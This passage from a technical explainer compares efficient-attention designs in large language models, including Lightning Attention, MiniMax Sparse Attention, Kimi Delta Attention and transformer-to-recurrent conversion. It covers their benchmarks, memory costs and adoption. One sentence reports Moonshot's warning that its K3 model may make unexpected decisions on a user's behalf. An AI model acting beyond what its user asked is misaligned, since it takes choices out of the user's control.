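The two may already have known each other's work. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) cites cosFormer, a 2022 paper on linear attention whose authors include Zhong and a Junjie Yan, possibly the founder. The people behind these competing layers form a fairly small community. Zhong wrote another of the cited papers with Songlin Yang, who later made the delta rule practical for layers like Alibaba's.

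Early on, the team trained a purely linear model with about 15 billion parameters that came close to a transformer. Li reports that as the models grew, they had trouble retrieving exact details from long texts. MiniMax's technical report, *MiniMax-01* (2025), describes purely linear models with between 410 million and 7 billion parameters that matched transformers on most tasks but fell short on "needle in a haystack" tests, which hide one fact in a long text and ask for it. These results suggest that size was not the cause. The 15-billion-parameter model probably had the same weakness, which the early tests may not have measured.

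MiniMax had hoped to use as little full attention as possible, but it settled on one full-attention layer after every seven linear ones. Zhong later described this as a fallback.

### How Lightning Attention works

Lightning Attention is linear attention with a fixed rate of forgetting. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) gives the update for each head as

Sₜ = γSₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

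where γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that belongs to the head and never changes with the text. A head with γ = 0.99 keeps 37% of a token's original contribution after 100 more tokens, and about 0.004% after 1,000. A head with γ = 0.999 still keeps 37% after 1,000. Mamba-2 and gated DeltaNet compute their decay from the current token, so they can hold on to a surname and let a comma fade. Lightning Attention can't make that choice, and it has no delta rule to correct what the table already holds.

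Its advantage is speed. Like Mamba-2, it computes a score table within each block of text and passes a state from one block to the next. For n tokens, heads of size d and blocks of B tokens, the work grows in proportion to

nd² + nBd

whereas full attention needs work in proportion to n²d. With d = 128 and B = 256, the cost per token is about 49,000 units at any length. Full attention needs 128 million units per token for a million-token text.

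MiniMax compared the training speeds of 3-billion-parameter models on texts of 1,024 to 65,536 tokens. Lightning Attention's speed stayed constant across that range. Of the linear layers tested, which included Mamba-2, only Lightning Attention was faster than a highly optimised version of full attention.

MiniMax based the 7:1 ratio on experiments and on a practical target, which was to process a million tokens on one machine with eight processors and 640 GB of memory. At 8 bits each, the model's 456 billion parameters take up 456 GB, which leaves 184 GB. Each full-attention layer in Text-01 stores 4 KiB per token in 16-bit form, so the ten full-attention layers need 40 GiB for 1,048,576 tokens. The states of the 70 Lightning Attention layers add only 140 MiB. If all 80 layers used full attention, they would need 320 GiB, which would not fit.

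### What the preliminary experiments tested

According to 李, MiniMax did about 3,700 preliminary training runs, varying the size, design and settings, before it began training the full model in mid-2024. The technical report describes the main comparisons.

In one set, MiniMax trained transformers, purely linear models and 7:1 hybrids with 70 million to 7 billion parameters on up to 300 billion tokens. It then fitted a curve relating each design's training loss (its error in predicting the next token) to the computation used, C:

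transformer: 3.71 × C^−0.0798

hybrid: 3.48 × C^−0.0763

The hybrid's loss is lower across the range MiniMax tested, but the transformer's falls slightly faster. By these formulas, the ratio of the hybrid's loss to the transformer's rises by about 2.4% with every thousandfold increase in computation. The difference between the exponents is so small that it could be noise. Still, the curves gave no reason to expect the hybrid's lead to grow with scale.

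The gap was much larger with sliding-window attention. MiniMax built hybrids that used windows of 256 to 1,024 tokens in seven of every eight layers. These trained about as fast as the Lightning Attention hybrid, but at 3 billion parameters the best of them scored 57.9 on the needle test, compared with 98.0 for the Lightning Attention hybrid.

The hybrid also beat the transformer at retrieval, which surprised the team. Their explanation is that softmax attention, written as a recurrence, has a smaller running state than Lightning Attention. This explanation is unconvincing, because it implies that a purely linear model should retrieve best. It also leaves out the KV cache, which softmax attention rereads for each new token.

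The largest matched comparison of the layers used a mixture of experts with 28 billion parameters, 5 billion of them active, trained on a trillion tokens. The hybrid scored higher than the transformer on six of eight benchmarks, including BBH, a collection of varied reasoning tasks (32.2 to 28.2). On MATH, a set of competition problems, the hybrid scored 6.8 and the transformer 4.6. Because both models failed more than 90% of the problems, these scores show little about how well either design sustains a long chain of reasoning, which is where problems later appeared.

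MiniMax released Text-01 in January 2025 and promoted Lightning Attention as an alternative to the traditional transformer (MiniMax, 2025). Text-01 could process texts of up to 4 million tokens. To make this possible, MiniMax had rebuilt much of its training and serving software, because existing programs were designed for softmax attention. In June it released M1, a reasoning model built on Text-01 that could write up to 80,000 tokens before finishing an answer.

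### Why M2 returned to full attention

Four months later, MiniMax released M2 with full attention in every layer. In *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, Haohai Sun, who led M2's pretraining, writes that during Text-01's development the hybrid looked as good as full attention on the tests everyone used, including MMLU, BBH and MATH, but that at a larger scale it had clear deficits in complex multi-hop reasoning.

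Multi-hop questions require several lookups in sequence. Suppose one page of a file says that Ms Lee manages a contract and a much later page says that Ms Lee works in Oslo. To say which city the contract is managed from, a model has to find the name and then use it to find the city. Sun doesn't explain why the hybrid did worse. One possibility is that a model with ten attention layers has fewer opportunities than one with eighty to make a second exact lookup that depends on the first.

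MiniMax then developed new small-scale tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention on them. But Sun could not tell whether those tests would still predict performance in larger models, or whether the hybrid had other undiscovered weaknesses. Finding out would have taken a great deal of computation, which linear attention was meant to save.

The software was also immature. Linear attention was more sensitive to low numerical precision, and MiniMax had already run into serious precision problems when training M1 with reinforcement learning. It also needed good ways to reuse work between requests that begin with the same text, and to check several drafted tokens at once. Sun thought these problems could be solved, and Nvidia has since dealt with similar ones in its Mamba hybrids.

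Sun's account deserves some weight because MiniMax had invested so heavily in the hybrid and had every reason to want it to succeed. However, it includes no scores for the multi-hop problem. The later technical report, *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), repeats the claim, but its attention tables compare full attention with sliding-window hybrids, which MiniMax had also tried for M2:

| Test | Full attention | Sliding-window hybrid |
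|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| Finding the most common words in 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| The same task in 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 54.7 | 50.2 |
| Simulated customer service, telecoms | 32.5 | 21.0 |
| Simulated customer service, retail | 62.3 | 67.5 |

These results show that a weakness can go unnoticed until the text gets long. They are weak evidence about Lightning Attention, which had easily beaten sliding windows in MiniMax's earlier tests. MiniMax also made the hybrids by modifying a model already trained with full attention. Sun suspects that such a model develops its retrieval heads early in pretraining and can hardly rearrange them afterwards, so a hybrid trained from scratch might have done better.

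Comparing M2 with Text-01 doesn't help either, because M2 has about half as many parameters and MiniMax trained it on different data with a heavy emphasis on software agents.

Many readers took the decision as proof that efficient attention had failed. In *Trouble in LA LA Land*, tscholak (2025), whose team was building hybrids, objected that MiniMax had not said so, and Sun wrote that the company was still working on efficient attention. Other companies were moving toward linear attention. Raschka notes in *Beyond Standard LLMs* that Moonshot released Kimi Linear, a new linear-attention hybrid, in the same month as M2.

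### M3 and sparse attention

MiniMax replaced full attention eight months after returning to it with M2. The company wanted models that could work for hours as agents, and an agent's input keeps growing as it accumulates web pages, code, error messages and its own earlier steps. With full attention, each further step takes more computation. When MiniMax announced M3 in June 2026, it described this growth in computation as an inherent flaw of full attention and introduced MiniMax Sparse Attention to avoid it.

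The new layer keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens but reads only some of them. In *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026) divide the text into blocks of 128 tokens. A small index component computes its own queries and keys, scores every earlier token, and gives each block its highest token score. The layer then selects 16 blocks, always including the current one, and applies ordinary softmax attention to the tokens in them, at most 2,048. It selects blocks separately for each group of query heads that share keys and values.

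Using the maximum score matters with blocks of 128 tokens. If one token scores 10 and the other 127 score 0, the block's average is less than 0.1, but its maximum is 10, so the layer can still find that token. Alibaba's sparse layer uses averages, but over blocks of only four tokens.

MiniMax can't train the index on prediction errors alone, because each block is either selected or skipped, so small changes to the index usually don't change the selection. Like Alibaba, MiniMax runs full attention while the index learns to imitate it, and then switches to reading only the selected blocks.

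The saving is large but has a ceiling. In the test model that Lai and colleagues describe, each layer has 64 query heads and 4 key-value heads, all of size 128. For a text of N tokens, their formulas give these costs per token, if the index vectors also have 128 entries:

full attention: 16,384 × N

sparse attention: 512 × N + 67 million

At N = 1,048,576 the ratio is 28.4, which matches the reduction in attention computation that they report. At 32,768 tokens it is 6.4. The ratio can never exceed 16,384 ÷ 512 = 32, however long the text, because the index still has to score every earlier token. At a million tokens, this scoring accounts for almost 90% of the layer's remaining computation. The total therefore still grows with the square of the text's length, although far more slowly than before, whereas Lightning Attention has no quadratic term.

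MiniMax's best-known claim about M3 is that, at a million tokens, the whole model needs a twentieth of M2's computation per token. The company also says M3 reads prompts more than 9 times as fast and generates text more than 15 times as fast, though it has over twice as many active parameters. But M2 supported only 192,000 tokens, far fewer than the million used in the comparison, and the saving is much smaller for ordinary requests.

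To test accuracy, Lai and colleagues trained three versions of a model with 109 billion parameters, each on 3 trillion tokens. One used full attention, one used sparse attention almost from the start, and one switched from full to sparse attention after 2.6 trillion tokens.

| Test | Full attention | Sparse almost from the start | Switched to sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 67.0 | 67.2 | 66.8 |
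| BBH | 67.7 | 66.6 | 66.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 76.2 | 77.7 | 73.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 61.0 | 64.0 | 57.9 |
| RULER, 32,000 tokens | 75.0 | 77.5 | 75.7 |

After further training on long texts, the switched version scored 72.1 on RULER at 128,000 tokens, compared with 72.0 for full attention. It did somewhat worse at finding and ranking relevant documents (32.5 compared with 34.6), and Lai and colleagues acknowledge that a gap in long-text retrieval remains.

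This comparison is much better matched than the one MiniMax published for M2. But several of the tests, including MMLU and BBH, are ones that Sun said had failed to reveal the earlier hybrid's weakness. The layer attends to up to 1.6% of the text at 128,000 tokens but only 0.2% at a million, so good results at the shorter length don't guarantee good results at the longer one. MiniMax seems to have accepted a risk with sparse attention that it had refused to take with linear attention eight months earlier. The cost of running long agents had grown, and sparse attention, unlike a recurrent state, doesn't permanently discard anything.

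Sparse attention was also easier to adopt. Lai and colleagues kept the softmax so they could reuse as much existing software and hardware as possible. A recurrent layer would have had to be good enough to justify replacing some of that software again.

### What happened to the people and the method

By Sun's account, the team had already repaired linear attention's known weakness, as far as its small-scale tests could show, but was put off by the possibility of others. 李 likewise describes full attention as a kind of insurance against losses of ability that nobody could anticipate. Worry about undiscovered flaws might lead a funder to support unusual architectures, but it gives a developer about to spend most of its budget on one model a reason to choose the familiar architecture, whose behaviour its engineers know better.

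Losing the method's main advocate may also have played a part. Zhong's departure became public in late October 2025, and MiniMax responded that he had resigned six months earlier, according to AI Technology Review's *MiniMax Senior Research Director Zhong Yiran resigned six months ago* (2025). That would put his resignation before the release of both M1 and M2. No source reports that he left over the architecture, or that MiniMax would have kept Lightning Attention if he had stayed. The sparse attention paper lists Sun as an author, but not Zhong or Zhen Qin, the lead author of many of the linear-attention papers that Text-01 drew on.

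MiniMax was the only company that had trained a model of that size with Lightning Attention. When it dropped the method, no outside group could continue the experiment on the same data. MiniMax hasn't published the findings from most of those 3,700 runs, so outsiders can't properly check its reasons for the change.

Other developers did use the method, though. MiniMax had published the design and the weights, and Ant Group, the Chinese payments company, used Lightning Attention in Ling 2.5. That model has about a trillion parameters, more than twice as many as Text-01. It has the same 7:1 ratio, but its attention layers use multi-head latent attention, which stores keys and values in compressed form. MiniCPM-SALA, released in February 2026, combines Lightning Attention with sparse attention.

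Ling 2.5 uses Lightning Attention even though MiniMax dropped it, but this doesn't show that MiniMax was wrong to do so. Ling's developers report that it runs 3.5 times as fast as Moonshot's Kimi K2 on texts of 32,000 tokens. As Raschka notes, that figure compares two complete systems with different numbers of active parameters, so it doesn't isolate the effect of Lightning Attention. It also doesn't measure multi-hop reasoning. Alibaba's success with gated DeltaNet doesn't settle the question either, because that layer can correct its memory and Alibaba uses twice MiniMax's share of attention layers. To find out whether Lightning Attention itself was the problem, someone would have to train a large 7:1 hybrid and a matching transformer on the same data, and publish how each performs as the number of hops increases.

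## Kimi Delta Attention: one laboratory's layer used by others

In October 2025, the same month MiniMax returned to full attention, Moonshot AI published a linear-attention layer called Kimi Delta Attention. Moonshot, a Chinese company, was already an established AI developer, and its large Kimi K2 models had no recurrent layers. By November 2026, the new layer made up about three-quarters of the sequence layers in Moonshot's flagship model, and at least two other developers, Z.ai in China and Yandex in Russia, had also built it into their models.

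### A decay rate for each channel

For each token, gated DeltaNet computes one decay rate per head and shrinks the head's whole table by that rate. Kimi Delta Attention computes a separate rate for each channel, meaning each entry of the key.

Suppose values are single numbers and a table with two channels holds (4, 4). If the layer computes decay rates of 0.9 and 0.5, the table becomes (3.6, 2.0). Gated DeltaNet would have to use one rate for both channels, and a rate of 0.7 would give (2.8, 2.8). After ten tokens at rates of 0.9 and 0.5, the first channel would keep 35% of its original content and the second 0.1%. A head can therefore keep one item through a long passage while quickly clearing another.

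After the decay, the layer applies the delta rule as before. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) sets out the full update, which is equivalent to

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁Dₜ + βₜ(vₜ − Sₜ₋₁Dₜkₜ)kₜᵀ

Dₜ is a table with the decay rates on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so multiplying by it scales each channel separately. To continue the example, suppose the layer now stores 5 under the key (0, 1) with β = 1. The decayed table returns 2.0 for that key, so the layer adds 3.0 and the table becomes (3.6, 5.0). If all the rates in Dₜ are equal, the formula is the same as gated DeltaNet's. The correction strength βₜ is still a single number for the whole head.

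The extra decay rates make the layer harder to compute. To process a block of tokens in parallel, the software needs a score for every pair of tokens, reduced by the decay between them. With one rate per head, it can compute the ordinary scores and then apply the decay. With a rate for each channel, it has to multiply each query by the accumulated decay and divide each key by it, and the accumulated decay can become extremely small. A channel that halves at every token shrinks to about 0.00000006 of its original size after 24 tokens, which is the smallest positive number the common 16-bit format FP16 can represent.

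In *Kimi Linear*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) limited this problem by restricting a more general update. Their version cuts the number of steps that need special numerical care from four to two and removes three matrix multiplications. As a result, their hybrid processes prompts about as fast as a gated DeltaNet hybrid.

The layer shares contributors as well as formulas with earlier work. Yu Zhang, the paper's first author, belonged to the Flash Linear Attention team, and Songlin Yang, another author, helped invent gated DeltaNet.

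### The test of layer ratios

Moonshot tested five layer ratios in a small mixture-of-experts model with 16 layers and about 650 million active parameters. It compared them by perplexity, which expresses a model's uncertainty about the next token as a number of equally likely options, so lower is better.

| Layer ratio | Perplexity on training text | Perplexity on validation text |
|---|---|---|
| 0:1 (attention only) | 9.45 | 5.77 |
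| 1:1 | 9.29 | 5.66 |
| 3:1 | 9.23 | 5.65 |
| 7:1 | 9.23 | 5.70 |
| 15:1 | 9.34 | 5.82 |

Moonshot chose a ratio of 3:1, which did as well as 1:1 with half as many attention layers. The differences between ratios were small, and the models were trained on texts of only 4,096 tokens, so the test is weak evidence about retrieval from long texts, for which hybrids need attention most. AI21 had found almost no difference between 3:1 and 7:1 in its small models. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) recommends ratios from 3:1 to 6:1.

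*What Broke & Why* (2026) calls Moonshot's test definitive and says the teams behind Kimi, Qwen and Olmo Hybrid reached the 3:1 ratio independently. But Alibaba had published Qwen3-Next, with the same ratio, the month before *Kimi Linear* came out, and Moonshot's authors included people who had helped develop Alibaba's layer. The agreement is therefore less impressive than three separate discoveries would be.

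### A matched comparison with full attention

For its main experiment, Moonshot trained three models, each with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, on the same 1.4 trillion tokens. One used multi-head latent attention, a compressed form of full attention, in every layer. The other two were 3:1 hybrids, one with gated DeltaNet and one with Kimi Delta Attention.

| Test | Full attention | Gated DeltaNet hybrid | Kimi Delta Attention hybrid |
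|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 47.2 | 47.9 | 51.0 |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 71.6 | 70.6 | 72.9 |
| MATH | 54.7 | 54.1 | 54.7 |
| EvalPlus (Python) | 59.5 | 63.1 | 60.2 |
| Average of all 14 pretraining tests | 68.1 | 68.6 | 69.7 |
| RULER | 81.3 | 80.5 | 84.3 |
| Average of eight long-text tests | 52.2 | 51.2 | 54.5 |

The abstract's claim that the new hybrid beat full attention on every task is slightly exaggerated. The hybrid scored higher on 13 of the 14 pretraining tests and tied on MATH. After instruction training, full attention scored higher on two of 12 tests, and it also did better on three of the eight long-text tests. Moonshot then trained both models further on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning, using identical settings, and the hybrid improved faster.

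The lead of 1.6 points after 1.4 trillion tokens falls between Alibaba's lead of nearly four points after 480 billion tokens and Nvidia's lead of 0.3 points after 15 trillion. The lead is smaller where training was longer, which fits the idea that hybrids mainly learn faster at the start. But the three experiments used different layers, models and tests, so the pattern may be a coincidence.

On long texts, the gated DeltaNet hybrid did worse than full attention and the Kimi Delta Attention hybrid did better, which suggests that the separate decay rates help the model retain relevant information. Moonshot also found that adding explicit position signals to the attention layers lowered its hybrid's long-text average from 54.5 to 51.8. Alibaba had drawn the opposite conclusion from its own hybrid, so findings about one hybrid may not apply to another, even a closely related one.

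### Memory and speed

Seven of the 27 sequence layers in *Kimi Linear* are attention layers, so the KV cache is about 74% smaller than it would be with attention in every layer. This is consistent with the saving of up to 75% that Moonshot reports.

The hybrid's speed advantage grows with prompt length. It processed prompts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens about as fast as the full-attention model, but was 2.3 times as fast at 512,000 tokens and 2.9 times as fast at a million. It could also generate up to six times as many tokens per second at a million tokens, partly because its smaller cache leaves room to process more requests at once.

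Moonshot released the code for the new layer and a version of the 48-billion-parameter hybrid trained on 5.7 trillion tokens. The 1.4-trillion-token comparison used text from Kimi K2's pretraining data, and the post-training used examples and methods from earlier Kimi models. Like Nvidia and Alibaba before it, Moonshot changed the sequence layers and kept most of its pipeline.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) announced a model nearly 60 times as large. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for each token, and can process about a million tokens of text and images. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July 2026, making K3 the largest open-weight model at the time. K3 is the clearest evidence so far that a layer first proposed as a replacement for attention can do most of the sequence processing in a model near the frontier.

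Of K3's 93 sequence layers, 69 use Kimi Delta Attention and 24 use full attention in the compressed form, with an added gate on the output. The full-attention layers are every fourth layer and the last one, the same pattern as in the 48-billion-parameter model. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Raschka describes K3 as essentially a scaled-up production version of that model.

The memory savings also hold at K3's scale. Each of its 69 Kimi Delta Attention layers has 96 heads, and each head keeps a table of 128 × 128 32-bit numbers. The tables take 6 MiB per layer, or 414 MiB in total, regardless of text length. If each of the 24 attention layers stores a compressed vector of 512 16-bit numbers per token, together they need 24 GiB for 1,048,576 tokens, while using attention in all 93 layers would require 93 GiB.

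Moonshot says that K3 improves "overall scaling efficiency" about 2.5-fold over Kimi K2, meaning that it gets more capability from a given amount of computation. *Kimi K3* (2026), the technical report, attributes this gain to all of the model's changes together, including the new layer, sparser experts (16 of 896 active per token), and better training methods and data.

Another change, Attention Residuals, alters how information passes from layer to layer. A layer takes a weighted mixture of earlier outputs instead of one running sum, and computes the weights with a softmax, much as attention does for tokens. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) attributes a 1.25-fold gain in compute efficiency to this change alone. If the gains multiply, everything else, including the experts, the data and Kimi Delta Attention, accounts for a factor of 2.0.

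### Standing against closed models

On release, K3 came close to the best closed models. Moonshot AI compared it with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, among others. K3 scored 88.3 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, against 88.0 for Fable 5 and 88.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It trailed both on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, scoring 67.5 against 70.0 for Fable 5 and 73.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It was further behind Fable 5 on Humanity's Last Exam without tools, scoring 43.5 against 53.3. Moonshot acknowledged that K3 was weaker overall than both closed models.

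In Moonshot's comparison of six models, K3 scored highest on AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over long documents, with 74.7 to GPT-5.6 Sol's 73.7 and Fable 5's 70.0. A model can evidently do well on long texts with a fixed-size memory in three-quarters of its layers, at least when the remaining layers can still access the whole text.

Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro on 4 November. It keeps the 69 Kimi Delta Attention layers but replaces the 24 full-attention layers with DeepSeek Sparse Attention, a method from another Chinese developer. In these layers, an indexer selects up to 2,048 earlier tokens for each new one. Raschka reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on an index run by the independent tester Artificial Analysis. Anthropic and OpenAI had meanwhile released Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and the best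 open-weight models were still some months behind the best closed ones.

### Adoption by Z.ai and Yandex

Other developers could use the layer without Moonshot's involvement because its formulas, code and trained models were public. By late 2026 it appeared in models from three companies:

| Model | Developer | Kimi Delta Attention layers | Attention layers | Layer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Linear | Moonshot AI | 20 | 7 full | 2.9:1 |
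| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 69 | 24 full | 2.9:1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 69 | 24 sparse | 2.9:1 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Z.ai | 34 | 11 sparse | 3.1:1 |
| AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B | Yandex | 36 | 12 full | 3:1 |

GLM-5.3-Flash has 320 billion parameters, 18 billion of them active. Z.ai's documentation, *GLM-5.3-Flash*, says only that the model combines linear and sparse attention. vLLM's *GLM 5.3 Flash* identifies the linear part as Kimi Delta Attention, and Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes* gives the layer counts and identifies the sparse part as DeepSeek's. Z.ai added a step that compresses every four of the indexer's keys into one, which resembles the four-token blocks in Alibaba's sparse layer.

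The average cache per layer is 4.4 times smaller than in GLM-5.3. Only 11 of the 45 layers keep a growing cache, so the switch to recurrent layers alone would make it about 4.1 times smaller. Z.ai also reports a threefold cut in attention computation, even though GLM-5.3 already used sparse attention. The company says it is now applying the same method to larger models, so its next flagship may use the layer too.

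Yandex has published more about its reasons. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model for the company's Alice assistant with 80 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. The first version of the design was Qwen3-Next's, including its gated DeltaNet layers. In tests on models with 5 to 15 billion parameters, Yandex replaced gated DeltaNet with Kimi Delta Attention and measured these changes:

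- Training loss fell by about 0.02.
- Mathematics scores rose by 2 to 6 percentage points.
- MMLU-Pro rose by 5 points.
- Scores on educational tasks and on extracting information from text rose by 2 to 4 points.

The benchmark gains matter more than the fall in loss. When Yandex ranked its experimental models by their loss on held-out training text, the ranking agreed only 42% with one based on benchmark scores. Agreement rose to between 87% and 94% when Yandex measured loss on carefully selected text. This lends some support to Moonshot's method in its ratio test, which used high-quality validation text chosen to differ from the training text.

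Yandex also adopted Attention Residuals, which lowered the loss by about another 0.017 in similar tests. It then checked its choices at full size by training four models on 2 trillion tokens each, adding one group of changes at a time. New data raised the average score from 63.0 to 67.0, the new architecture raised it to 68.6, and new training settings raised it to 69.1, so the data added more than twice as much as the architecture. The architecture helped most with programming and exam questions, while the mathematics average fell slightly, from 72.8 to 72.1, despite the gains in smaller models.

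For a funder, this case differs from AI21's. The layer's inventor was already a large developer, and its rivals adopted the design within about a year without buying a company or hiring a team. Publishing a useful layer openly can therefore spread it quickly, whether or not anyone intends it as a hedge.

### A shared layer as a shared cause of failure

A flaw in the layer would spread just as quickly. Suppose two models with Kimi Delta Attention each fail on 10% of cases, and a weakness in the layer makes both fail on the same 2%. If their other failures are independent, both fail on about 2.7% of cases, compared with 1% if all their failures were independent. The weakness would cause a fifth of each model's failures but three-quarters of the failures they share.

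A flaw in the recurrent layers could have large effects. *What Broke & Why* reports that removing the recurrent layers from a hybrid increased perplexity more than 35,000-fold, while removing the attention layers increased it about 82-fold. Starting from a perplexity of 6, a 35,000-fold increase would give 210,000, which is worse than random guessing among K3's 160,000 or so possible tokens. The recurrent layers clearly do far more than save memory, although removing layers is a crude test because there are three times as many recurrent layers and a trained model cannot adapt to the change.

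*Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026), which compares sequence layers in tiny Greek and English models, reports a small arithmetic fault in Kimi Delta Attention that did not appear in gated DeltaNet or attention. A model that continues from a saved state should produce the same result as one that processes the whole text again. The gated DeltaNet and attention models passed all 520 checks of this on real documents, but the Kimi Delta Attention model passed 518. Both failures came near the end of one Greek document, and neither changed the model's top choice of token. The researchers fixed the fault by adding numbers in a fixed order at higher precision and recomputing the text in blocks of 64 tokens. Nothing suggests that the same fault affects K3.

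A broader weakness may come from how developers train these hybrids. In *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures* (2026), a modified training method raised the average score on six recall tests from 26.7 to 31.3 for a Kimi Delta Attention hybrid with 390 million parameters. Models with 180 and 250 million parameters improved by nearly four points each. Ordinary training apparently leaves small hybrids worse at recall than their design allows. If the same is true of large hybrids, companies that use the layer with ordinary training could all have this weakness.

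Some possible flaws would affect more than these three companies. Like gated DeltaNet, Kimi Delta Attention computes its decay rates from the current token's vector, so it may share Mamba-2's difficulty with phonebook lookups. Both layers also use the delta rule, so a fundamental problem with that rule could affect Alibaba's models as well.

Models with a common layer can still differ in their training, but their layer ratios are similar and some now use the same types of attention. All five models in the table are within a few percent of 3:1, and *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) finds that attention makes up a median of one quarter of the sequence layers in seven models from 2026. K3 and GLM-5.3-Flash used different types of attention, but K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3-Flash both combine Kimi Delta Attention with DeepSeek's sparse attention. *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention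 Language Models* (2026) uses one pair of smaller models as the closest available substitute for both the Kimi and GLM families, although it notes differences such as GLM's indexer.

Models that share Kimi Delta Attention can still differ because of their training. Z.ai pretrained GLM-5.3-Flash on its own collection of 30 trillion tokens of text and images, and Yandex used its own web crawler and search index. These collections surely overlap, but the models learned from different mixtures. Training can also matter more than the layer for behaviour that worries users. Moonshot warns that K3 may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf, and attributes this to training that emphasised long, difficult tasks. A transformer trained on similar tasks might well do the same, and another developer could use the layer without producing that behaviour.

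Yandex's previous large Alice model began from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and could have inherited that model's mistakes. The new one began from random weights, so it is probably more independent of Qwen, but it uses Moonshot's layer, and any flaw in that layer could affect it too.

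## Trained transformers converted into recurrent and hybrid models

Nvidia, Alibaba, MiniMax and Moonshot mostly pretrained their hybrids from scratch, which few other organisations can afford. A developer with less money can instead convert another company's trained transformer by replacing attention layers with recurrent ones. Training the converted model can take less than a ten-thousandth of the tokens used to train the original, but the method still depends on a transformer that has already been trained.

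### Copying the attention weights

Conversion relies on matching attention's query, key and value to Mamba's C, B and x. In *The Mamba in the Llama*, Wang, Paliotta and colleagues (2024) copied the weights that produce an attention layer's queries, keys and values into the parts of a Mamba layer that produce C, B and x. They also kept the transformer's feed-forward networks, which process each token separately. Attention has no equivalent of Mamba's decay (A) or step length (Δ), so the new layers had to learn those in training.

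To test how much copying the weights mattered, they converted Zephyr-7B, a chat model based on Mistral 7B, with and without it, keeping half of the attention layers. After brief training, the version with copied weights had a perplexity of 2.09, close to the original's 2.02, while the version with random weights had 7.4. After the full training, the copied version scored 48.0 on MMLU, while the random one scored 26.2, barely better than guessing.

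Copying the transformer's weights still leaves the new layer's memory badly adjusted. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Taylor-Calibrate* that much of a converted gated DeltaNet model's training can go into correcting poor starting values for its decay and gates, which the transformer lacks. Their method sets these values using statistics from the transformer's attention, so that they reflect its behaviour from the start.

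### Imitating the original

Goldstein, Alcaide and colleagues (2025), in *RADLADS*, converted Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters into versions of RWKV, a recurrent design with no attention at all. After copying the attention weights, they ran each new layer alongside the attention layer it would replace and trained it to give the same output. A common loss for this step is the average squared distance between the two outputs over a text of T tokens:

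(1/T) Σₜ ‖hₜ − ĥₜ‖²

Here hₜ is the attention layer's output for token t, and ĥₜ is the new layer's output for the same token. This step used 100 million tokens, and skipping it made the final model much worse.

They then removed the attention layers and trained the whole model to give the same next-token probabilities as the original. The loss at each position is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

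Σᵥ p(v) log(p(v) / q(v))

The sum runs over every possible next token v, where p(v) is the original's probability and q(v) is the new model's. Suppose the original gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the new model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The loss is 0.9 × log 1.5 + 0.1 × log 0.25, or about 0.23, and it reaches zero only when the new model also gives 0.9 and 0.1. The correct token doesn't appear in the formula, so if the original gives a wrong token a probability of 0.9, training pushes the new model to do the same.

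For the largest model, this step took 500 million tokens. Goldstein and colleagues recommend a third step, training on another 100 million tokens of longer texts without the original model as teacher. All three steps together use 700 million tokens, less than 0.005% of what Alibaba used to train the original. The first two steps took about 62 hours on a machine with eight AMD processors, and the researchers put the cost of the whole conversion at under $2,000.

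The converted 72-billion-parameter model scored 77.5 on MMLU, compared with 83.4 for the original, and beat the original on four of six other tests. But all of these tests use short texts, so they do little to test a recurrent memory.

Goldstein and colleagues also tried random attention weights. The results were consistently worse but "surprisingly reasonable", whereas Wang and colleagues saw a near-collapse. The layer-matching step, which Wang and colleagues didn't use, may have made up for the missing weights. Both teams suspect that most of a model's knowledge is in its token-by-token networks, which conversion keeps.

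### Choosing which attention layers to keep

Removing more attention makes a converted model worse. Wang and colleagues converted Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct using about 20 billion tokens and kept different shares of its attention layers. These are the results with Mamba-2; the original's MMLU score comes from Goldstein and colleagues:

| Attention layers kept | MMLU | MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10) |
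|---|---|---|
| All (the original) | 63.9 | 8.0 |
| Half | 55.7 | 7.3 |
| A quarter | 53.7 | 6.7 |
| An eighth | 50.8 | 6.5 |
| None | 45.2 | 5.6 |

Wang and colleagues spaced the remaining attention layers evenly, as most pretrained hybrids do. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling to Hybrid Attention Models via KL-Guided Layer Selection*, found a better way to choose them:

1. Convert every attention layer to a recurrent one, here gated DeltaNet.
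2. Put one of the original attention layers back, train the model again, and measure its KL divergence from the original.
3. Repeat this for every other layer, restoring one at a time.
4. Keep attention in the layers that brought the model closest to the original, and convert the rest.

They tested the method on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which has 36 layers. With nine attention layers, the converted model scored 86.3 on the long-text test RULER, compared with 69.0 when the attention layers were evenly spaced. With five, the scores were 66.2 and 44.1. Scores on short common-sense questions hardly depended on the number of attention layers, and a model with only one scored close to the original.

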